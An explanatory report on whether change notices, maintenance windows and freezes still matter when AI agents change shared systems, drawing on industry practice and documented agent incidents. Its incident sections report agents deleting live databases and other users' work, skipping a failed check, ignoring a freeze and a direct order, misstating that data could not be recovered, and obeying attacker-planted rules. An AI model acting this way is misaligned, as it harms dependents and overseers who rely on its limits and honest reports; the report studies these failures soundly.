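# Why change notices, maintenance windows and freezes still matter for AI agents on shared infrastructure

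## What are change notices, maintenance windows and freezes for?

Software teams use change notices, maintenance windows and freezes to manage changes to systems that other people rely on. In a change notice, the team tells those people what will change or has changed, when, and what they should do about it. A maintenance window is an agreed period to which a team confines disruptive work. A freeze is a period when nobody makes changes, or nobody makes changes of a certain kind. These practices developed in organisations, among people with colleagues, managers and a staff rota.

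Some of this work now falls to AI agents. An agent here is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running commands or editing data, to complete a task. Its user is the person who gives it the task. Often no organisation is involved, only one person giving one instruction, so it is reasonable to ask whether the old practices still serve a purpose.

The purpose of change notices, maintenance windows and freezes depends on who else the work affects. A dependent is a person or system, other than the user and the agent, that relies on something the agent can change. For example, a customer who logs in to a website depends on its database of accounts, and so does a script that copies the database every night. A job can have far more dependents than it seems to. Grafana's *Maintenance* (2026), a notice from a company that sells monitoring software, announced a restart of the databases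 behind its Auth API, the component that handles access. The company expected trouble only for customers who were managing access policies during a 15-minute slot, but it warned everyone in the affected regions because all of its cloud services depend on that component.

A shared environment is a system whose state matters to at least one dependent. An isolated environment is one whose changes reach no dependent, such as a disposable copy with no outside connections. These definitions apply regardless of who owns the system or how many people have a password, so a database with one owner and one login is a shared environment if somebody else's report draws on it.

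### What each practice lets other people do

A change notice lets people prepare. *Change Management*, a handbook page from the large software company GitLab, gives the example of a big customer that postpones a software release to avoid GitLab's maintenance window. Mathenge and Hall's *Change Enablement in ITIL 4* adds the examples of a marketing team that would rather not launch a campaign while key systems are down and a service desk that needs to know why it may get more calls. Because preparation takes time, GitLab aims to announce major downtime five to six weeks ahead, then reminds customers two weeks, one week, three days and one day before.

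Notices also help after something breaks, because whoever investigates the failure wants to know what changed recently. GitLab gives this as a reason for recording the riskier switches its developers flip in the live product. Mathenge and Hall say the change schedule, the shared calendar of planned changes, remains useful to investigators for the same reason once the changes are done. A late notice is therefore still worth sending, though it is less useful than an early one.

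A maintenance window schedules disruptive work for a time when it will do the least harm. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on how the company runs its services, describes the website where advertisers set up and monitored their campaigns. Most of them did this during business hours, so Google decided that regular scheduled outages were acceptable and did not count them as unplanned downtime. Someone also has to be available during the window to repair any damage. GitLab tells its engineers to consider low-traffic periods for risky work, but also to start early enough in their own working day that several hours remain for problems to show up. The two can conflict, since the quietest hour for customers may be when the engineer is asleep, so whoever chooses the window has to settle that conflict in advance.

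A freeze stops changes during periods when failure would be unusually expensive or the people who could fix it are away. *Code Freezes* (Orosz, 2023), a survey of practice at technology companies, found both reasons. Thanksgiving week includes Black Friday, the highest-revenue day of the year for most online retailers. Between Christmas and New Year, sales are less of a concern, but much of the staff is on holiday. GitLab's strictest lock covers Thanksgiving week and 20 December to 5 January, with an exception for changes needed to fix a serious incident.

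Few freezes stop everything. At Microsoft's search engine Bing, Orosz reports, experiments already under way could continue while new ones had to wait. At Meta, teams working on internal tools could usually go on releasing changes, while teams close to advertising revenue were much stricter. The restriction was tightest where a failure would cost most. (Whether windows and freezes reduce harm in practice is a separate, empirical question.)

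### A real notice, line by line

On 27 August 2026 Grafana warned customers in India and Japan about database work planned for 30 September. The notice, *Scheduled Database Maintenance* (2026), is short, and almost every line serves a different reader. It addresses customers in general, so the readers described below are inferred from its content.

| Content of the notice | Who needs it | What that reader can do |
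|---|---|---|
| Work runs from 12:00 to 15:00 UTC, in the India and Japan regions | Every customer | Stop reading, if based elsewhere; otherwise move a product demonstration |
| Most interruptions last a few minutes; some may last longer or overlap | The engineer on call | Treat a brief failure in those hours as expected, and look into one that continues past them |
| The screens for Agent Observability, a product for monitoring AI agents, will not be available | Anyone planning to check on an agent that day | Check beforehand, or wait |
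| Evaluations and background jobs pause, then resume automatically | The owner of those jobs | Leave them alone, and avoid running them twice |
| The service drops any monitoring data sent to it while it is down | Whoever reads the record later | Keep a separate copy, or mark the gap |
| Assistant chats, automations and the Slack and Microsoft Teams bots stop | Staff who use a bot and may never open Grafana itself | Do the task by hand |
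| Forecasting and outlier detection stop | A team that counts on them to spot trouble | Watch by other means, and not take silence for good health |

The line about dropped data matters most because it describes the only loss that can't be repaired afterwards. A paused job resumes and a screen comes back, but data that the service never stored is gone. Someone comparing monthly figures in November, who has never seen the notice, could mistake a gap of several minutes for an agent that crashed or had nothing to do. Grafana also specifies that the loss covers only the minutes of actual interruption, not the full three hours. Without that detail, a cautious analyst might throw out a whole afternoon of good data.

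Grafana probably also chose hours when most local customers would be away, though it doesn't explain the choice. The window in the first notice falls between 21:00 and midnight in Tokyo and between 17:30 and 20:30 in India, where some offices may still be open when it starts. Eight minutes after that notice, Grafana posted a second one for Australia with the same text but a different window, 18:00 to 21:00 UTC on 1 October, which is 04:00 to 07:00 in Sydney.

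A change notice can be useful even when readers don't need to act, because it saves them the work of finding that out. Grafana (2026) announced that its main product would be down for 5 to 15 minutes on 12 November. It told customers that alerts and scheduled reports might be affected, but that the service would recover automatically and they didn't need to do anything.

### Telling people and asking permission

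Grafana had already decided to do the work. It used these notices to let other people plan around that decision, not to ask its customers for consent. Change notices, maintenance windows and freezes are all coordination norms, which let people who share a system plan around each other's changes. Approval norms instead settle who may authorise a change, usually through a change board or a second reviewer.

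Approving a change and notifying people about it are separate tasks, though organisations tend to group them under change management. *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues, 2011), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a nine-step process. Someone requests a change and records the request; staff then decide whether the change needs formal control, analyse its effect on security and test it. At the sixth step, a configuration control board, typically two or more people, approves the change. At the seventh, authorised staff carry it out and notify users, management and the help desk, especially if the work will interrupt the service or alter what it does. The last two steps are checking the result and closing the request. Approval and notification involve different people, and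 the help desk needs to hear about a change even though, unlike the board, it can't stop it.

ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, similarly distinguishes permission from communication. According to Mathenge and Hall, a change authority gives permission, and this may be a board, a supervisor or even a customer. The change schedule is for communication and helps teams avoid conflicts. Mathenge and Hall add that communication is necessary whoever the authority is.

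One kind of norm can also apply without the other in practice. GitLab sorts changes into four levels of risk. Changes at the lowest level, which are routine or fully automated, need no approval, but engineers still record them, mainly so that others can see them.

The same message can serve either purpose, depending on who receives it. CSF Tools' *CM-3*, which reproduces a NIST control for federal systems, includes an automated notice that works as an approval requirement, because it goes to the approving authorities and blocks the change until they respond. Freezes can also require approval. Orosz reports that teams at Amazon needed a director's permission to release on a restricted day and a vice-president's on a blocked day. Johnson and colleagues list change windows among the tools for limiting unauthorised changes, a purpose that has little to do with customers' convenience.

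The distinction between approval and coordination still holds in these mixed cases, and it matters a great deal for an agent. If the only person with authority over a system tells the agent to change it, the agent has all the approval it needs. But that instruction doesn't coordinate the change with those who depend on the system, because they don't receive it.

### The case against bothering

The rival view is that these practices serve no purpose without an organisation. A lone user has no change board to convene, no colleagues to read a notice, and no on-call team whose absence would justify a freeze. On this view, an agent that drafts an announcement for an empty channel, or waits until Sunday night to spare co-workers who do not exist, is copying the habits of companies it has read about while its user waits.

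People who run small operations often act as if this were right. Orosz found that smaller businesses were less likely to have a formal freeze, and that companies growing without outside investment seemed the least likely to do anything different over the holidays. *ITIL 5, AI, and the New Shape of Change Enablement* (Alstrom, 2026), published on a community site run by ITIL's owner, concedes that small teams often see change management as paperwork, and as optional or too heavy to be practical. Even GitLab's handbook calls traditional change management "red tape" and makes avoiding as much of it as possible an overriding objective.

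One solo programmer reached the same view and then partly reversed it. *my new best friend the code freeze*, a blog post from April 2026, describes how its author had grouped freezes with practices that "really don't apply to solo development". The author then imposed a two-week freeze on a set of instruction files for AI agents, with a warning to the agents at the top of each file. This is weak evidence against the rival view, because the freeze was meant to stop the author from endlessly polishing the files, and no outsider needed protecting.

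The official definitions are also very broad, which supports the rival view. AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4* quotes ITIL's definition of a change as the addition, modification or removal of anything that "could have a direct or ...". An agent that announced every such change would overwhelm its readers, and GitLab itself warns that too much information makes people lose focus.

Much of this is correct, particularly about approval, but it seems weaker in assuming that notices, windows and freezes exist for co-workers. Google scheduled its outages around advertisers, and Grafana's warnings went to customers. Alstrom similarly replies, on behalf of small teams, that customers as well as colleagues need to know what to expect.

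### The claim, and an invented shop

This report examines the claim that a coordination norm keeps its purpose whenever someone relies on what an agent changes, whoever employs that person, and that someone nearly always does. The claim doesn't require a lone user to set up a change board or an agent to get a second signature, and a change notice can be one line of email. It would fail if agents did most of their work in isolated environments, or if people who rely on the agent's changes gained nothing from warning or timing when an agent, rather than a person, makes the change.

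Suppose a woman runs an online shop by herself, and she alone decides what happens to its database. While tidying up, she asks an agent to delete a table that looks unused. The shop's own code doesn't refer to it, and she doesn't remember what it was for. But once a quarter, a job belonging to her outside accountant reads that table and uses the figures to prepare the shop's accounts.

The accountant and the job are both dependents, so the database is a shared environment even though one person owns it. This counts against the rival view, which holds that there is nothing to coordinate because the owner has authority over the table and has given approval. The accountant is also an unseen dependent, meaning one that appears neither in the agent's instructions nor in anything the agent has looked at so far.

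Each of the three practices would help the accountant. Given a notice, the accountant could object or copy the figures first. A window could schedule the deletion for a time when both the accountant and the owner were working, well away from the day the job runs. A freeze on deletions around the end of the quarter would cover the days when a missing table would make the accounts late. The accountant doesn't have to be on the payroll for any of this to work, but the agent or the owner does have to realise that the accountant's job exists. A month of database logs with no sign of the job is weak evidence that it doesn't exist, because it runs only four times a year.

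## How often does an agent work where nobody else is affected?

The shop whose database looked private but had two dependents is an invented example, so it isn't evidence of how common such cases are. Nobody has directly measured how often an agent's work affects nobody else. There are two reasons to think this is rare. A task that looks private can affect other people in many ways, and some indirect figures about what agents do also suggest it.

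### Five routes to other people

One way work can affect other people is through code they import. Programmers publish small bundles of code, called packages, in public registries, and building a program automatically fetches the packages it uses. In March 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu was in a dispute with the messaging company Kik over the name of one of his packages. npm, which ran the registry, decided in Kik's favour. Koçulu then removed that package and 272 others, including left-pad, which adds characters to the start of a text until it reaches a set length. Left-pad was about a dozen lines long and had over 15 million downloads, as Denbraver notes in *package deletion policies* (2025).

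Shortly after 2:30 that afternoon, Pacific time, npm began seeing hundreds of failures a minute. Many thousands of projects failed because they used left-pad, either directly or through other projects. Within ten minutes another programmer, Cameron Westland, had published an identical replacement as version 1.0.0. The errors continued because several popular tools depended on left-pad through another package that required exactly version 0.0.3. npm eventually restored the original from a backup, which it had never done before. The disruption lasted two and a half hours.

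Kik's own builds failed too. In MetaFilter's *I've liberated my modules* (2016), a discussion thread from that week, a commenter quoted the company's head of messenger, who said Kik used a tool that depended on left-pad through a long chain of other packages. The team was confused at first. Kik had been arguing with Koçulu about a name without realising that its software depended on his code.

Koçulu owned the packages and npm's rules let him remove them, so he needed no further approval, but he didn't warn their users. Under npm's current rules, an author can remove a package more than 72 hours old only if no other package in the registry depends on it, it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, and it has a single owner. Otherwise, npm recommends deprecating the package, which leaves it working and warns everyone who downloads it. The warning serves as a change notice to users the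 author doesn't know.

Even the registry has no record of some projects that depend on a package. When npm first tightened its rules, it gave the example of an invented package, "superfoo". No published package depends on superfoo, but a consultancy has used it for years in private applications.

Agents, or at least AI assistants, now work on code of this kind. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found signs of AI involvement in 41 of 1,734 active repositories (2.4%) in August 2025 and in 276 of 1,793 (15.4%) in July 2026. Most of these signs were developers' statements that AI had helped them. Agents working under their own names wrote only 0.41% of the July commits (recorded changes), so the growth is mainly in assisted work.

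A change can also affect other people through data that their systems read. The accountant's quarterly job was an invented example, but *The Rollback Is the Product* (2026), by the blogger paddo, recounts a real one at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions made a query return duplicate rows. The extra rows made a file used by Cloudflare's bot detector too large for the space set aside for it, which crashed the program that passes on web traffic. The outage lasted nearly six hours, although the change had not touched the bot detector or any website.

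Data can also pass through several agents. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an accounting agent that reads payroll data, a finance agent that puts the result in a budget report, and a sales agent that sends the report to a customer. The example is invented and concerns leaks, but a mistake in the payroll data would pass from agent to agent in the same way.

Credentials and quotas are easier to overlook, because the agent may be using a login that belongs to its user. An agent can reach a user's Google Drive with the user's own password or with an API token, a kind of password for programs, as Stein notes in *How are AI agents used?* (2026). Other programs may use the same token. Suppose the shop owner asks an agent to replace an old token for her email service, and a script that sends order confirmations still relies on it. Customers stop getting confirmations,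 even though the agent never opened the script. Quotas can cause the same problem. If the account can send 1,000 messages a day and the agent uses them all on a test, the script can't send any more that day.

Networks and computers often have several tenants. On 29 October 2025, paddo reports, Microsoft's traffic-routing service Azure Front Door failed for eight and a half hours. Customer configuration that Microsoft called "valid and non-malicious" had passed through two versions of the control system and triggered a dormant bug. The outage is good evidence that tenants can affect each other, but it does little to show that they should warn each other, since no customer could have foreseen the failure and only Microsoft was in a position to manage the risk.

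The most obvious dependents are the customers of the finished service. In April 2026, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about the quality of its coding agent, Claude Code, to three changes it had made. According to paddo, Anthropic had reduced the model's reasoning effort to gain speed, introduced a bug that discarded some of its thinking, and told it to be less verbose, which made its code worse. Customers whose results got worse would have had trouble telling whether the fault was in the product or in their own work.

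Software that agents build can have outside users too. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined applications that people had built by describing what they wanted to an AI. About 96% were web applications. The study found running applications that outsiders could reach, as well as stored code, though this doesn't show that anyone visits the applications.

The outages in this list became well known because they were severe, and none was attributed to an AI agent. They show how a change can affect people its author wasn't thinking about, but we can't use them to estimate how often that happens.

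### What the figures measure

In March 2026, Stein, at the UK AI Security Institute, published the broadest study of what agents can do. It covers tools that developers offer to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main open standard for connecting agents to tools. Stein searched GitHub and a registry of MCP servers, the programs that supply the tools. After filtering, 19,388 servers remained, with 177,436 tools.

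A language model then sorted the tools into three groups: perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people who checked samples agreed with the model 81% of the time. Action tools made up 36% of the tools. Weighted by downloads, their share rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

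Agents seem to be moving from reading things to changing them, but this doesn't show that the changes affect other people. A download shows that somebody installed a server, but not that an agent used it, and Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers. Stein also assumed that each installation meant one use of every tool on the server. "Action" includes running code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment for experiments, where the effects may stay inside. The study also leaves out tools that companies build for their own private use, so it may miss some changes that do affect other people.

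Stein's closest measure to a count of dependents is a rating of how much is at stake, taken from a US survey that asks workers how their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and money. Most action tools served occupations in the middle of the scale, such as computer systems administration. But each tool gets the rating of its occupation, so a systems administration tool that renames a file on the administrator's laptop would get the same score as one that deletes the company's customer records.

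Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined actions instead of tools. It used Claude, Anthropic's model, to classify a sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

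These numbers are reassuring about permanent damage and are fair evidence against the claim, but a reversible action can still hurt people before anyone reverses it. npm restored left-pad the same afternoon, but thousands of projects had already failed. A human in the loop doesn't guarantee that other people are protected either, because that human may be the user, who could know as little about the accountant's job as the agent does. Anthropic also can't tell real work from tests in this sample, and several of the riskiest groups of actions looked like security evaluations.

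Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, provides a third figure. It said in a press release on 17 June 2026 that coding agents now triggered more than half of the deployments on its platform, up from less than 3% six months earlier. A deployment puts a version of a site or application online, so this figure is a closer measure of effects on customers than an installation count. But paddo points out that it includes previews, which are temporary copies for checking a change before it goes live, and that agents create a lot of them. Sometimes only one developer may see a preview. Vercel hasn't said what share of agent deployments reach the public, and it published the figure while launching products for agents.

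None of these figures measures how many people or systems depend on what an agent changes. Stein counted tools and downloads, Anthropic counted actions, and Vercel counted deployments. The claim that agents rarely work where nobody else is affected is an inference, based on the many ways changes spread and the growing share of agent activity that changes things. It seems reasonable, but the figures above don't prove it.

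### When the agent really is alone

Some work does affect only the user. An agent can write and repeatedly break a program inside a throwaway container (a sealed environment with its own files), then delete everything. It can draft a letter on the user's laptop that nobody else has opened. It can experiment in a new cloud account that holds no data and serves no customers. In these cases, nobody else would need a change notice, and waiting for a quiet hour would only delay the user.

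Agents may do a great deal of work that affects nobody else. A single OpenAI test in July 2026 launched tens of thousands of agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). There is similar evidence from ordinary programming. In *AIDev*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) collected 932,791 pull requests, or proposed code changes, that agents wrote across 116,211 repositories. Only 2,807 of those repositories, about 2.4%, had more than 100 stars, which GitHub users use to bookmark projects they like. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) used only this popular group, partly to avoid abandoned and single-author projects full of unmaintained code.

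In the same group of popular projects, *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that only 39.7% of agents' pull requests drew a review or comment from an account other than the author's. The share that drew outside interest is probably lower, because some agents post under their own accounts, and the other account could then belong to the person who launched the agent.

Stars are a poor guide to whether others rely on a project, though. The consultancy in npm's example could use superfoo for years without starring it. Pull requests also miss much of what agents do. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found that a census of pull requests overlooks 79% of the projects whose commits show use of Claude Code. It also found that projects tend to adopt agents either at the very start or after years of development, when other people may well rely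 on the code.

Agents also don't work mainly for lone programmers. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) looked for files that agents use or leave behind. Among older projects, it found such files in 11% of those with the fewest contributors and 22% of those with the most. Among new projects, the share was between 55% and 64% regardless of the number of contributors. However, one individual had created more new repositories with traces of agents than Microsoft had.

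Whether "rarely" is right depends largely on whether we count actions or tasks. A coding agent might edit files and run tests two hundred times in a private copy before anyone adds the result to the real project. If we count actions, work that affects nobody else is probably common. "Rarely" is more plausible if we count tasks, because people usually ask for a website, a package or a report to use it, often with other people. Change notices, maintenance windows and freezes then matter when the work leaves the private copy, and an agent can skip them for the two hundred steps before that.

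### What makes an environment isolated

For an agent's changes to reach no dependent, four conditions need to hold together:

- The environment has no outside connections. A container with internet access can still publish a package, send an email or alter a remote database.
- It holds no shared credentials. A token that other programs use gives the agent a way to lock them out or exhaust their quota.
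- No data persists after the work ends. A folder that the container shares with the laptop survives when the container doesn't.
- Nobody except the user will read or run the result later. A draft meets this condition until the user sends it to someone.

A container can easily fail several of these conditions at once, for example if the user gives it internet access and a GitHub token so that the agent can fetch code. A fresh account stops being isolated when its first customer signs up. Isolation can therefore end partway through a task without anyone changing the agent's instructions.

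People can also be mistaken about isolation from the outset, as METR found with agents "meant to be fully isolated from one another" that shared a package service. (How an agent can check a particular environment is a separate problem.)

Sandbox services are themselves shared. E2B, which provides sandboxes over the internet, announced a maintenance window for upgrading part of its infrastructure. It warned that users might have intermittent trouble creating, pausing, stopping or listing sandboxes, and that operations relying on its database might fail for about a minute. Here the notice benefits the agent and its user, who can put off a long job or retry a failed request. An agent that deletes its own temporary files in a sandbox should still disturb none of E2B's other customers, but one that opens thousands of sandboxes at once might slow the service for all of them.

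## What happened when agents treated shared systems as their own?

Agents have stopped other people's work, taken a customer-facing service offline and deleted live databases, and several of these incidents are reasonably well documented. The ideal evidence that coordination norms still matter for agents would be a case where an agent mistook a shared system for its user's own, skipped a change notice, maintenance window or freeze for that reason, and caused somebody else harm that following the norm would have prevented. None of the best-known cases clearly meets all three conditions.

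### Other people's branches and jobs

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on an internal log of incidents with the company's models. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program. Programmers keep local branches on their own machines and remote branches on a server, where colleagues may be using them too. The agent listed the remote branches, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local ones.

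In another example, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a cluster of linked computers. The agent looked up the cluster's jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job could have belonged to someone else.

Anthropic may have simplified the details of both examples, since it adapted them to explain a safeguard in which a second AI model checks actions before they run. It confirms that an agent deleted remote branches but doesn't say whether anyone lost work.

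In its safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a researcher who asked an earlier version of the model to end one evaluation run that had stopped producing useful results. The model shut down all similar evaluations on the server, including those that other users were running. It had been specifically warned to be careful about this.

The other users depended on the server and lost runs that Anthropic calls costly. The simplest remedy was to stop only the evaluation the researcher had named, in which case nobody else would have needed a warning. A notice would still have been a useful second defence, because the model would have had to list the evaluations it was about to stop and the people running them. That list would probably have shown that the command would stop too many evaluations. If the model had missed this, the other users could have objected. However, the model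 had already disregarded one warning, so it might have disregarded a rule about notices too.

### Overeager actions and honest mistakes

Anthropic separates two causes of incidents like these, overeagerness and honest mistakes. It also lists two others, instructions planted by an attacker and a model pursuing a goal of its own. An agent is overeager when it understands what the user wants but takes a step the user wouldn't approve, such as using a password it happened to find or deleting something in its way. It makes an honest mistake when it misjudges the blast radius, meaning everything a change could affect if it goes wrong. For example, it may wrongly assume that a shared resource is a test copy or that a branch is its own.

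These causes need different remedies. An agent that makes an honest mistake doesn't realize there is anyone to warn, so a rule about warning people won't help unless the agent first looks for them. An overeager agent may already have the information it needs. In another example from Anthropic's log, an agent's command to release software failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skips the check. Knowing more about who depended on the system might not have stopped it.

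Anthropic blames overeagerness for both the branch deletion and an attempt to change the structure of a live database. But the deletion could equally have been an honest mistake, if the agent wrongly believed that every old branch on the server belonged to its user. An outsider can't tell which from the action alone, and the agent's later explanation may be unreliable.

A clearer honest mistake came to light in October 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its models had acted on outside websites during internal tests. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, one unreleased research model had a practice copy of a government form to work on. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form. In a separate test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission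 but submitted the form several times, apparently because it expected one more confirmation page.

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that a US State Department spokesman also counted 20 visa applications from Anthropic's agents. All were incomplete, so the department didn't process them. Anthropic judged the practical effect of the incidents to be minimal. That seems fair for the applications, though someone still had to work out where they had come from.

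Advance notice would have let the agencies recognise and discard the test forms. But the testers didn't intend to send any, so they had no reason to warn the agencies. Anthropic told the agencies afterwards and cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations. Cutting off access was probably a better fix than giving notice, because an agent without internet access can't submit the real form by mistake.

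### A freeze that one person declared

The Replit incident of July 2025 looks most like the invented shop, because one person was working with an agent on a database and had declared a freeze. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the online software business, was trying out Replit, whose agent builds applications from a user's descriptions. Fortune, citing Lemkin's social media posts, reports that the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze". The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

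The agent wouldn't have deleted the database if it had kept to the freeze. But nothing suggests that it broke the freeze because Lemkin had no colleagues. It also disobeyed his direct order not to proceed without human approval, and an agent that disobeys direct orders could break any norm, even one whose purpose it understands.

The agent told Lemkin that it had panicked when some queries returned empty results, and it apologised for destroying months of work. It also said he couldn't roll the database back to an earlier state, but he recovered the data manually. Because the agent was wrong about whether the data could be recovered, its account of why it deleted the data deserves little trust.

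Another possible cause is that the agent mistook live data for test data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent had been working "in development", the area for building and testing, and had deleted data from production, the live version. Replit then began separating the two databases automatically. If that was the cause, the separation would have protected the data even from an agent that ignored the freeze. Replit also improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat.

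It is less clear whether anyone besides Lemkin was harmed. *SaaStr*, a page in the AI Incident Database's public catalogue of AI failures, lists the end users of Lemkin's database among those harmed but doesn't specify what they lost. The Stack, a technology news site, called "production" a rather grand word for a pet project that Lemkin had built quickly to test Replit, and noted that he hadn't published his exact prompts. It also found the rollback feature described in Replit's introductory documentation.

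The case is good evidence that an agent can break a freeze that exists only as an instruction. It is weak evidence of harm to dependents, because we can infer little about that harm from the number of records. An executive whose name is in a database doesn't necessarily rely on it, and may not even know that it exists.

### When customers lost a service

In mid-December 2025, AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, had a 13-hour interruption to Cost Explorer, which customers use to see what they are spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to carry out certain changes. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro had chosen to delete the environment and rebuild it. Amazon disputes this account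 of the cause.

AWS confirmed to Reuters that the feature had gone down, but Amazon blames user error, not AI. It says someone had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions), which could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon describes the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one region, which it elsewhere identifies as one of its two in mainland China, and says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption.

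These accounts are compatible on the main point. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. That explains how Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it chose deletion over a smaller repair. Amazon has a product to defend, and the newspaper's sources were anonymous. Neither account gives the exact task or what Kiro checked before acting, so we can't tell whether it overlooked the customers or considered them and expected a short interruption.

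The reports identify a second person's approval as the missing safeguard. According to the Financial Times, AWS would normally require it, but the engineers didn't need it in this case. AWS later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems and gave staff more training. The Decoder argues that adding these measures only after the incident fits poorly with Amazon's claim that user error was to blame. The criticism is fair but not decisive, because a second reviewer can also catch user errors such as a badly configured role.

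Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Such prompts may be weak protection, since Anthropic found that users of its own coding agent accept 93% of them.

A notice to customers would have let them download their cost figures in advance. The lack of inquiries suggests that few needed to, since someone who finds a spending report unavailable can often come back the next day. A notice to colleagues might have achieved more, because someone on another team could have asked why Kiro or the engineer planned to delete and recreate the environment. That is speculation, but it fits one senior AWS employee's complaint that this and a second outage were "small but entirely foreseeable". The second involved another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer, and Amazon says it didn't affect any customer-facing service.

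The harm to outsiders was clearer at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. In April 2026 its founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote that an agent had deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The agent ran in the coding tool Cursor and used the model Claude Opus 4.6. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* reports that the backups were lost too and that systems were down for more than 30 hours. The rental businesses relied on the database but had nothing to do with the agent's task.

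The agent hit a credential mismatch during what should have been routine work. By its own later account, it decided to fix the mismatch without asking, and nobody had requested a deletion. This looks like what Anthropic calls overeager behavior, although the agent could also have misjudged what the database was for. Most of the story comes from Crane and from that account, and some commentators noted that user error couldn't be ruled out.

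There is no report that PocketOS had a change notice, maintenance window or freeze in force. A warning at the moment of deletion would not have helped the rental firms, because nine seconds is too short for anyone to act. A warning some hours earlier would have let them copy the next day's bookings and, more importantly, given Crane a chance to stop the agent. A maintenance window might have moved the start of the outage to a quiet hour, but the outage lasted 30 hours, longer than any overnight window. Backups that the agent couldn't reach would probably have helped more than any of the three practices.

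A notice would also have been hard to apply here. Grafana planned its database work weeks ahead and could announce it, but the PocketOS agent decided on the deletion partway through another task. For a notice to work in such a case, the agent has to stop when it reaches an unplanned destructive step, tell someone and, most importantly, wait.

### A television season and a disputed agent

In October 2026, the Swedish version of the competition show *The Challenge* lost its finished season a few weeks before the premiere. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the edited episodes. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* quotes the newspaper's estimate that several hundred days of work were lost. The broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from 22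 November to 2027.

TV4 at first confirmed only a technical breakdown. After an investigation, it blamed "the human factor" and said AI wasn't responsible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The programme director blamed a failed backup system. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again.

TV4 explicitly denied that AI was the cause, and nobody has reported what task the supposed agent had, so the case shouldn't count as evidence about agents, even though "the human factor" could include a person giving an agent too much access. The case shows how many people can depend on a folder of files, since the broadcaster and the editors all had plans that assumed the season existed. A freeze on the finished files until broadcast would have protected them from a person or an agent if the server had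 enforced it.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

Press reports rarely include the full exchange between an agent and the people around it. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) could record such exchanges for *Agents of Chaos* because they set up the agents themselves. They ran six agents, each configured by its owner. The agents had their own virtual machines, where they could run commands and change files, and they communicated by email and through the chat service Discord. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

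Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to break them. The study describes eleven cases in which something went wrong. It didn't aim to estimate how often agents fail, because the team reasoned that one concrete example is enough to show that a weakness exists, just as a security tester only has to get in once.

Separate machines kept the agents away from the researchers' own files, but email and chat still connected them to other people. Several people other than the owners were affected:

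- Ash, one of the agents, gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, mostly unrelated to that researcher, and then the full text of nine that belonged to other exchanges.
- Ash also published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent. When one of them objected and kept rejecting its offers to put things right, Ash agreed to leave the chat server and then refused to respond to other users.
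- Another researcher persuaded Ash to follow a set of rules stored in a document that the researcher could edit. The researcher added a list of banned members, and Ash removed people from the server, including members of the research team.
- After the two weeks were over, a researcher posed as Ash's owner and reported a made-up emergency involving a dangerous man. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole contact list.

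In another case, an agent called Jarvis refused a direct request for a Social Security number but disclosed it when asked for the whole email that contained it. The researchers had planted the number and given the owner a fictional life story, so the harm was staged.

Change notices, maintenance windows and freezes would have done little about the leaked emails. Disclosing someone's private correspondence is no better at a quiet hour, and it needs the sender's permission. But if Ash had told the chat server's members and its own owner that it was about to remove the members, and why, someone would very likely have spotted the trick.

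The false emergency shows a risk of encouraging agents to send more notices. Ash promptly emailed a false warning to a wide audience, and within minutes recipients were asking the researcher about it. An agent that sends warnings readily can also spread an attacker's story, so it needs to check who is asking and whether the warning is true. The agents sometimes did check. One decoded the instructions hidden in a fake system update and refused to broadcast it to other agents.

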